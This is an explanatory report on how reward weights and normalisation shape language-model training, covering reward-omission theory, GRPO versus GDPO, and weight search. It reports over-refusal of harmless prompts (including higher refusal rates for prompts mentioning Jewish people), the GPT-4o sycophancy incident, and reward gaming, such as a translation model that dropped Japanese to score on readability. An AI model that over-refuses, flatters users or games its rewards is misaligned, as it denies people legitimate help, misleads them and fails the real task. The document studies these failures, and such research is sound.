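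Diminishing returns typically make the set bounded. This happens, for example, when utility and resource use are each a sum across attributes, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The table shows one path the system could take, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

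| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first, because the system starts with very little revenue or engagement. Designers who checked early would conclude that the reward was working. As the system keeps optimising the same reward, utility falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of utility in their own simulation, whichever two of the four attributes the designers chose to reward.

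The theorem concerns unlimited optimisation, but optimisation of a language model held close to its reference model may stop while utility is still rising. The result also depends on attributes competing for resources. If accuracy improves along with helpfulness, rewarding only helpfulness may do little harm to accuracy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two other ways to avoid harm from a reward that omits some attributes. If the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, an accurate reward for the remaining ones measures real gains. This is hard to arrange, because nobody has a list of everything the designers omitted. Alternatively, a person can revise the reward as the world changes. Regular revision guarantees an improvement if the person always rewards the attributes that currently matter most, the agent changes the world slowly between revisions, and it sacrifices one attribute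 only when it uses the freed resources for another. Without that last assumption, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

Even when a reward includes every objective, the wrong weighting can lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose reward rises with every attribute that people care about but trades the attributes off differently than people do. If the possible attribute levels are bounded, unlimited optimisation of some such reward will hold people's utility at or below a level η if and only if at least one Pareto-optimal outcome gives them utility of η or less. The proof constructs a reward that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum at that outcome. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that cares about both customer satisfaction and the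 number of meals served. With the wrong trade-off, it can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

This result shows what can happen, and Cross and colleagues make clear that they haven't estimated how likely training is to produce such a reward. They also allow any increasing function of the attributes, while a weighted sum can't reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, as B shows. Fixed weights may therefore rule out some of the bad outcomes, but not the worst one for the landlord, A, which the weighted sum selects at (0.7, 0.3).

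### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows what a shift between rewards may look like in a real product. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

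OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on reward signals from several sources, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It says that the set of signals and their "relative weighting" shape the final behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

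OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift. Adding a signal can reduce the primary signal's influence even if nobody changes the existing weights. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.7, and a candid answer scores one point higher on it than a flattering one. If the answers are otherwise equal, the candid answer leads by 0.7. If a thumbs-up signal is then added with a weight of 0.4, and the flattering answer scores two points higher on it, the flattering answer gains 0.8 and leads by 0.1. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no weights.

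OpenAI's release process for the update had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into the reward, so answers that earned a high reward through flattery could also do well in the trial.

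By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The case fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that a wrong weight was the cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It also saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company didn't report results from removing each change in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal's weight, its quality or the other changes.

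Both kinds of over-optimisation could have been involved. If a thumbs-up accurately recorded how much someone liked an answer, giving it too much influence over-optimised a genuine objective. But it was a poor proxy for what people wanted if they gave flattery a thumbs-up and would later regret it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which points towards a poor proxy. Kirk and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on people's ratings made models more sycophantic also suggests that such feedback is itself biased.

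Among other fixes, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also admitted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

### Refusing harmless requests

Conversely, a model with too much safety training may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, because the request contains the word "kill".

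*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals changed as three small open models were trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. There was no explicit weight on safety, but the number of refusal examples and the length of training play a similar role. As training continued, the models refused more toxic prompts and more harmless prompts that only looked toxic. The two larger models ended up refusing over 90% of the toxic prompts, but their refusals of the harmless lookalikes also rose above 20%.

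Some safety training has made models refuse far more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-trained versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Both versions were fully reliable at refusing harmful requests that they could retrieve directly, but less reliable when they had to piece a harmful request together from fragments. They were therefore not completely safe, even though they refused many more harmless prompts.

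Too much emphasis on safety only partly explains over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, and that models learn to refuse in response to both. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined why over-refusal persists even when the training data include harmless lookalikes with correct, helpful answers. They compared gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the model's parameters. The harmful examples had very similar gradients, so their effects accumulated. These gradients were also closer to those that would teach the model to refuse the lookalikes than to those that would teach it to answer them.

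A developer could respond by giving the harmful examples less weight, but Chen, Hao and colleagues warn that this may weaken refusals of dangerous requests. They instead removed the part of the harmless lookalikes' updates that lay along the main directions of the harmful examples, and trained the model to represent the two kinds of prompt more differently. Their method improved on the next-best methods by up to 14% in relative terms on over-refusal and up to 1.2% on safety. Part of an apparent trade-off between objectives can therefore come from the model's failure to tell prompts apart, which no choice of weights would fix.

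Differences between models support this. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from earlier generations. The models' refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful prompts (r = −0.03). Five of the models illustrate how widely combinations of these two rates varied on OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark.

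| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Complies harmfully with toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B does better than Llama-3-8B and Airavata-7B on both measures, so a trade-off with safety doesn't fully explain why those two refuse harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B and Falcon-3-7B look more like opposite choices about the trade-off, each slightly better than Qwen on one measure and much worse on the other. The low correlation is consistent with the findings of Lu and colleagues, who followed the same models through training, because different models can start from very different positions and still move along a trade-off as their developers add safety training. The figures for harmful compliance are less certain than those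 for refusals, because the two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges disagreed much more about harmful compliance.

Over-refusal affects some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A developer who looks only at the average refusal rate would miss this disparity.

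Recent commercial models still show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones, though there has been progress in reducing it. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

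Developers can also choose to accept some over-blocking. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has separate classifiers that block requests, so their strictness doesn't depend on the weights used in training. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks, and acknowledged that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's safeguards.

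## Making rewards comparable so that weights take effect

A weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, because scaling a reward is the same as scaling its weight. A developer who replaces a reward model that scores from 0 to 1 with a similar one that scores from 0 to 10 has in effect raised the objective's weight tenfold, although the weight vector is unchanged. For the same reason, lowering the weight of an objective that training has pushed too far can have much more effect than the developer intended, or almost none.

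### Effective weight

A reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the responses the model might give. A reward that is the same for every response has no influence, whatever its weight. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. An objective's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by the spread of its reward.

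In an invented example, helpfulness and brevity each have a weight of 0.5, and their rewards have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.3. A response one standard deviation above average in helpfulness gains 0.75 in the total, while one that is one standard deviation above average in brevity gains only 0.15. Helpfulness therefore has five times the influence, as if the standard deviations were equal and the weights were 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.17 for brevity. If the two rewards are independent and normally distributed, then when one of two responses is more helpful and the other is briefer, the more helpful one has the higher total 87% of the time. To give the two objectives equal influence, the developer would have to set the weights to 0.17 for helpfulness and 0.83 for brevity.

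*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when one reward has a larger spread than another. The researchers trained small language models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm described below, and at first simply added the two rewards. In the Japanese task, the readability reward had the larger spread throughout one model's training. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing Japanese at all, and one of its non-Japanese outputs scored 0.99 for readability. In the Chinese task, the share of the Llama model's outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after. With both rewards given the same spread, the share after training was 5.6%.

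The readability reward was also faulty because it rewarded text in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for such output cut its share to 1.2% without any rescaling. The scale problem had given a faulty reward enough influence to ruin the translations, much as an excessive weight would.

### Standardising, squashing and ranking

Developers can make rewards comparable in several ways, and each distorts something. The table applies three of them to four invented rewards.

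| Original reward | Standardised | Squashed | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.49 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |

Standardising subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but a single extreme reward affects all the other scores. For example, if the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 10, dividing by the sample standard deviation shrinks the gaps between neighbouring rewards among the first three to 0.24. Without the 10, those gaps would be 1.00.

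Squashing passes each reward through a curve that flattens at both ends, here 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). This limits the influence of extreme scores, but it also makes the gap between rewards of 3 and 10 smaller than the gap between 1 and 2. The result also depends on where zero is. Subtracting 3 from every reward first would widen the gap between 3 and 10 from 0.05 to 0.50, even though the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary.

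Ranking keeps only the order of the responses, so extreme scores and the choice of scale don't affect it. But a trivial difference counts as much as a serious one, which is a problem for safety because the worst response may be far more harmful than the next worst. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called RDPO that uses quantiles, which are closely related to ranks, but also accounts for the size of the differences.

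Developers who standardise must also decide which responses to use when measuring the spread. They can measure it once, on a fixed sample, and use the same constants throughout training, which amounts to a single known change in the weights. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this with constants from 2021 translation data, it prevented the failure almost as well as recalculating the spread for every prompt. But they found different averages and spreads in translation data from other years, and warn that this can make learning unstable.

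### How GRPO handles several rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) recalculates the spread for every prompt. It is widely used to train reasoning models, and works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. The developer's reward functions score each response, and the algorithm adds the weighted rewards into one total.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the response's *advantage*.
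4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a limit on how far a single update can go.

Standardising the total reward does not make its components comparable. In the example of helpfulness and brevity, GRPO divides both contributions by the same number, so helpfulness keeps five times the influence of brevity.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) identified another fault. The model can get no more encouragement for achieving two goals than for achieving one. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes/no rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and one response earns nothing. If the other earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). Each total is 0.5 from the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71). If the other response earns both rewards, the totals are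 (0, 2). The distances from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

When a group has two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their total rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Changing the weights then has no effect on the advantages unless it changes which response has the higher total. Larger groups preserve more information, but GRPO still gives responses with equal totals the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that standardising each reward separately can give such responses different advantages.

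### Standardising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues call their alternative *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO). It replaces GRPO's second and third steps with these:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardised reward by its weight and add the results.
3. Standardise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

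In the example, a response that beats its rival on one reward and ties on the other gets an advantage of 0.71 from the first and 0 from the second. A response that beats its rival on both gets 0.71 from each. Before the batch step, the advantages are therefore (−0.71, 0.71) for reward totals of (0, 1) and (−1.41, 1.41) for totals of (0, 2). The batch step rescales the advantages but keeps the two cases distinct.

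A weight has no effect if a developer applies it before standardising the reward, because the weight multiplies both the reward and its standard deviation and so cancels out.

Four months earlier, Ichihara and colleagues had published a method that also standardises each reward separately, but with equal weights and no batch step. They also analysed how this changes each reward's influence, measured by the reward's correlation with the advantage. If the rewards in the helpfulness and brevity example are uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20 under GRPO. With separate standardisation, both are 0.71.

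GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so all the totals are 1. The advantages on each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. This group therefore provides no training signal under GDPO either, although Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

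### Dividing by spread changes the weights

In GDPO, the larger a reward's spread, the less influence each point of it has. Its effective weights on the original rewards are w₁/σ₁, w₂/σ₂ and so on, where σ is a reward's standard deviation within the group. These weights differ from prompt to prompt and change during training.

For yes/no rewards, the change depends on how many responses pass. If 8 of 16 responses stay within a length limit, passing is worth 1.94 points more than failing after standardisation. If 15 of 16 do, passing is worth 4.00 points more. The length objective therefore counts about twice as much per response when nearly all responses pass, but has no effect once they all do. This may help explain why GDPO enforces length limits so strictly in the experiments below.

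GDPO also gives extra credit for rare successes. Suppose one of four responses is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and the last is both wrong and too long. The first three have equal total rewards, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.50. GDPO gives the correct response 0.63 and the short ones 0.37 before the batch step. A developer who cares most about correctness may welcome this, but would probably not want short responses to get the same bonus if they were the rare ones.

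Sometimes a difference in scale is intentional. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, one reward runs from −3 to 3 and the other from 0 to 1. If the designer chose the wider range to make the first reward count more, GDPO removes that emphasis, and the designer has to restore it with an explicit weight.

Dividing by a small spread can also amplify noise. If a reward model's scores for several near-identical responses differ by only 0.01, standardising stretches those differences to the same size as meaningful ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in GRPO's updates, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. GDPO may be more prone to this problem than GRPO, because in GRPO's total a larger reward can outweigh small random differences in another.

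### GDPO against GRPO

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, in which a model must call outside software with the right function names and parameters. The reward from −3 to 3 measured the correctness of the call, and the yes/no reward checked its format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test, averaged over five training runs.

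| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead in accuracy was smaller, at 40.9% to 39.2%.

The mathematics experiments had two equally weighted yes/no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length for every model. The accuracy gap was largest for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. But this model had scored 29.8% before training, and all three models lost accuracy on AIME under both algorithms. The share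 of responses over the limit fell from more than 70% to between 0.1% and 10.8%.

### The length-weight sweep

A developer who considers accuracy more important than brevity would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and training separate models with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The table gives the results on AIME, where the original model was 55.4% accurate and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of responses.

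| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase, and even then the model stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time. The small differences are uncertain because this AIME set has 30 problems with 16 responses to each, so one percentage point is about five responses.

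### Why an easy objective wins

Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the length reward being easier to earn than the correctness reward. A model can shorten almost any response, but it can't solve a hard problem just because it is rewarded for doing so. In their training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell at first. They conclude that the weights must differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty, and that even this may not work.

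Under GRPO, part of the explanation is that the weight can cancel out. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the totals in that group differ only in length reward. Write s for a response's length reward, s̄ for the group's average and σ for its standard deviation. The advantage is then

w · (s − s̄) / (w · σ) = (s − s̄) / σ,

which doesn't depend on w. A length weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short responses exactly as hard as a weight of 1. The push disappears only at a weight of zero.

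*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this cancellation on language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents earned a large reward for completing a task and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. The prediction reward had about the same influence at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents ended up completing 0% or 1% of their tasks. They had learned to predict their observations almost perfectly instead. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. The weight cancels only while the small reward accounts for most of the variation in the group.

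In the tool-calling experiment, by contrast, removing the division by the spread left the model unable to produce the right format. Both results could have the same cause. The division strengthens a small reward whenever the main reward doesn't vary, which helps if the small reward is for a necessary format and hurts if it distracts from the task.

Cancellation can't fully explain the length-weight sweep, because GDPO applies the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation and still gave similar results. Another reason for the similar results is that changing a weight changes the best response only if the weight crosses a threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem within the length limit and a 30% chance if it goes over. With a weight of 1 on correctness and w on length, the average reward is 0.1 + w for a short response and 0.3 for a long one. The short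 response is better whenever w is above 0.2, which is true of all four weights in the sweep. In general, going over the limit is better only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, it would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, which probably happens on few problems.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues found that changing the reward itself worked better. Their conditioned length reward is 1 if the response is both correct and within the length limit, and 0 otherwise, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief.

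The condition also changes the threshold. A short response now earns (1 + w) times its chance of being correct. The table compares two invented problems, and in both, going over the limit raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

| Chance if short | Chance if long | Short is better under the ordinary reward if | Short is better under the conditioned reward if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | w > 0.20 | w > 0.33 |
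| 10% | 30% | w > 0.20 | w > 2.00 |

On the harder problem, the long response is now better at every weight in the sweep, while on the easier one the best choice changes between weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The conditioned reward therefore lets the model write more when a short response would eliminate most of its chance of success.

With both weights at 1, the conditioned reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the original model's 85.6%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Liu and colleagues then repeated the sweep.

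| Weight on conditioned length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Under GDPO, almost the entire increase in over-length responses came with the first cut in the weight, from 1 to 0.75. The researchers describe a steady increase as the weight falls, but that fits only GRPO. Further cuts under GDPO made little difference to length, and no cut improved accuracy on AIME. Across all five mathematics tests, cutting GDPO's weight from 1 to 0.25 raised average accuracy only from 70.4% to 71.2%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 4.9% to 13.8%. The weight had more effect than before, but a developer still couldn't assume that a small change in it would produce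 a small change in behaviour.

The condition also works with more than two rewards. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues combined a reward for passing tests, a conditioned length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of contest problems, the models trained with GRPO and GDPO both passed 65.6% of the tests, but the GDPO model had fewer over-length responses (15.8% against 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%). *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) combines GDPO with a stricter condition to train a model that turns music files into readable code. If the code fails to run, a penalty replaces the rewards for reproducing the music and for readability.

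### Results from other researchers

Several other groups have found that standardising rewards separately helps. *Two is better than one* (2026) tests this step alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With separate standardisation, the model held its peak accuracy through training, while the version that added the rewards before standardising them peaked early and then declined. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training on one reward alone made results worse on the other. Training on both with GDPO improved faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and a human-preference score by 3.5%. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found GDPO 2% more accurate than GRPO on average at answering questions about images.

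Hu and colleagues found almost no benefit in most of their programming experiments. They trained four sizes of the same model with seven rewards, including rewards for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. The table gives the average share of problems the models solved on the first attempt on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
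| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO is the researchers' own method, so they had an interest in its success. It keeps GRPO's weighted total but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards correlate, not on their scales. For any one prompt, this changes the size of the update but not the balance between the objectives, so a reward with a large spread keeps its extra influence on the total. CorrGRPO still did better, which suggests that unequal influence wasn't the main problem in these experiments, where the designers had already given the most weight to passing every test.

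The most negative report is *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes four attempts to use GDPO and variants of it. None beat a simpler method that counted side rewards only when the answer was correct. The report attributes this to dilution of the correctness reward. The arithmetic supports this explanation. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards, each has a correlation of only 0.45 with the standardised total, compared with 0.71 when there are two. Rewards that measure nearly the same thing make the imbalance worse, because the total then includes the shared quality several times. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a summary of the team's own run logs, and one of the four runs ended when the computer ran out of memory.

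Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a general reward that tended to favour long responses and a second reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the general reward from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Standardising each reward separately gave scores of 5.51 and 0.44, close to those before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two opposed objectives matter equally. They acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when the objectives differ in priority, as safety and style do, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

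## Setting the weights by hand, by search or from people's choices

Making rewards comparable lets the weights take effect, but a developer still has to choose them. Setting the weights by hand requires only a judgement about what matters. Searching for them requires a score to maximise, such as accuracy on a benchmark. Fitting them statistically requires many people's choices between responses, and finding one user's weights requires choices from that user.

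### Weights as exchange rates

Weights are easiest to judge as exchange rates. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, a reward model from 2024, gives an example. The model rates each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and the card recommends this total for anyone who wants a single number:

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence + 0.55 · complexity − 0.4 · verbosity.

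A response with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 scores 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 1.1 − 0.8 = 7.9. One point of correctness offsets two points of verbosity. Wordier responses lose points because the weight on verbosity is negative. The weights don't sum to 1, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Exchange rates can expose trade-offs that a developer would reject. Suppose a second response is one point less correct and two points more complex, but otherwise the same. It scores 8.2 and beats the first. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset behind the model and what each rating means. By its guidelines, the second response reads as if an expert wrote it but leaves out a little information, while the first is complete and a person with a high-school education could probably follow it. Preferring the second response might suit a research tool, but it would be a strange choice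 for a general assistant.

A developer setting weights by hand can start by deciding how many points of one objective should offset a point of another. If one point of correctness should offset two points of verbosity, and one point of helpfulness should offset one and a half, the weights are 2 for correctness, 1.5 for helpfulness and −1 for verbosity. Five objectives require four such judgements. The method assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so an improvement in correctness from 0 to 1 counts as much as one from 3 to 4.

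Even well-considered weights may not produce the intended behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models with three rewards weighted 3:1:1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ended up producing similar, low-quality outputs whatever the input, and a Qwen model moved only partly in the intended direction. The paper suggests that training favoured simpler outputs too strongly for the weights to overcome.

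### Searching for weights

Wang, Dong and colleagues say that NVIDIA's weights are "based on a search for optimal weights" and use them to report results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher. When the researchers trained language models, they used only the first three weights, which exclude the questionable weight on complexity. They had found these three best at separating better responses from worse ones on RewardBench prompts.

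The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, a larger model trained on the same dataset, recommends different weights for the same attributes. The table also shows both sets of weights in a comparable form, with verbosity replaced by brevity (4 minus the verbosity rating) and the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

| Attribute | 70B weight | 340B weight | 70B rescaled | 340B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
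| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Verbosity (rescaled as brevity) | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A point of helpfulness is worth 0.81 points of correctness on the first card but only 0.41 on the second. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the human ratings, so moving weight from one to the other rarely changes which response wins, and a search can find quite different weights with almost the same accuracy. The drop is therefore unlikely to mean that helpfulness became half as important.

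The weights also poorly reflect each attribute's influence. *Poolwise* (2026) finds that two responses to the same HelpSteer2 prompt tend to have similar complexity (a correlation of 0.65), while their correctness is almost unrelated (−0.01). Given the spread of the ratings, the gap between two responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for correctness and 0.6 for complexity. With the 70B weights, correctness therefore has about 4.5 times the influence of complexity, although its weight is only 1.5 times as large.

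### What a search costs and what it can miss

Searching for weights on a benchmark of finished responses takes little compute, because the reward model scores each response once and each new weight vector only requires recomputing the weighted sum of those scores. Training a language model for each candidate vector takes far more. If the weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

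Researchers therefore often vary one weight at a time. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) did this for a model that predicts whether people are satisfied with AI-written summaries in search results, and found the best results with weights of 0.15 and 0.8. *OpenJarvis* (2026) varied each of four weights from a default of (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) without rescaling the other three. Changing one weight at a time can miss better combinations that require changing two together. Raising a weight without rescaling the others changes the balance between objectives, and can also make the whole reward larger relative to any penalty for leaving the reference model.

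Another check, which takes less compute, is to rescore existing behaviour. *GRACE-DS* (2026) recalculated the rewards for 3,360 recorded runs of data-science agents under several weight vectors. This can show whether a conclusion about those runs depends on the weights, but not how agents would behave after training with different ones.

A weight found by search may also suit only the model it was tested on. *OASES* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by looking up information, with an extra reward for useful intermediate steps. The best weight on that reward was 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 14 billion.

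In that case, the researchers could compare weights by whether they led to correct answers, because the intermediate steps mattered only as a means to that end. A developer who values both helpfulness and harmlessness for their own sake has no such measure. Any score that combines the two already contains a trade-off between them, and the search will find the weights that suit that trade-off.

### Tuning to a benchmark

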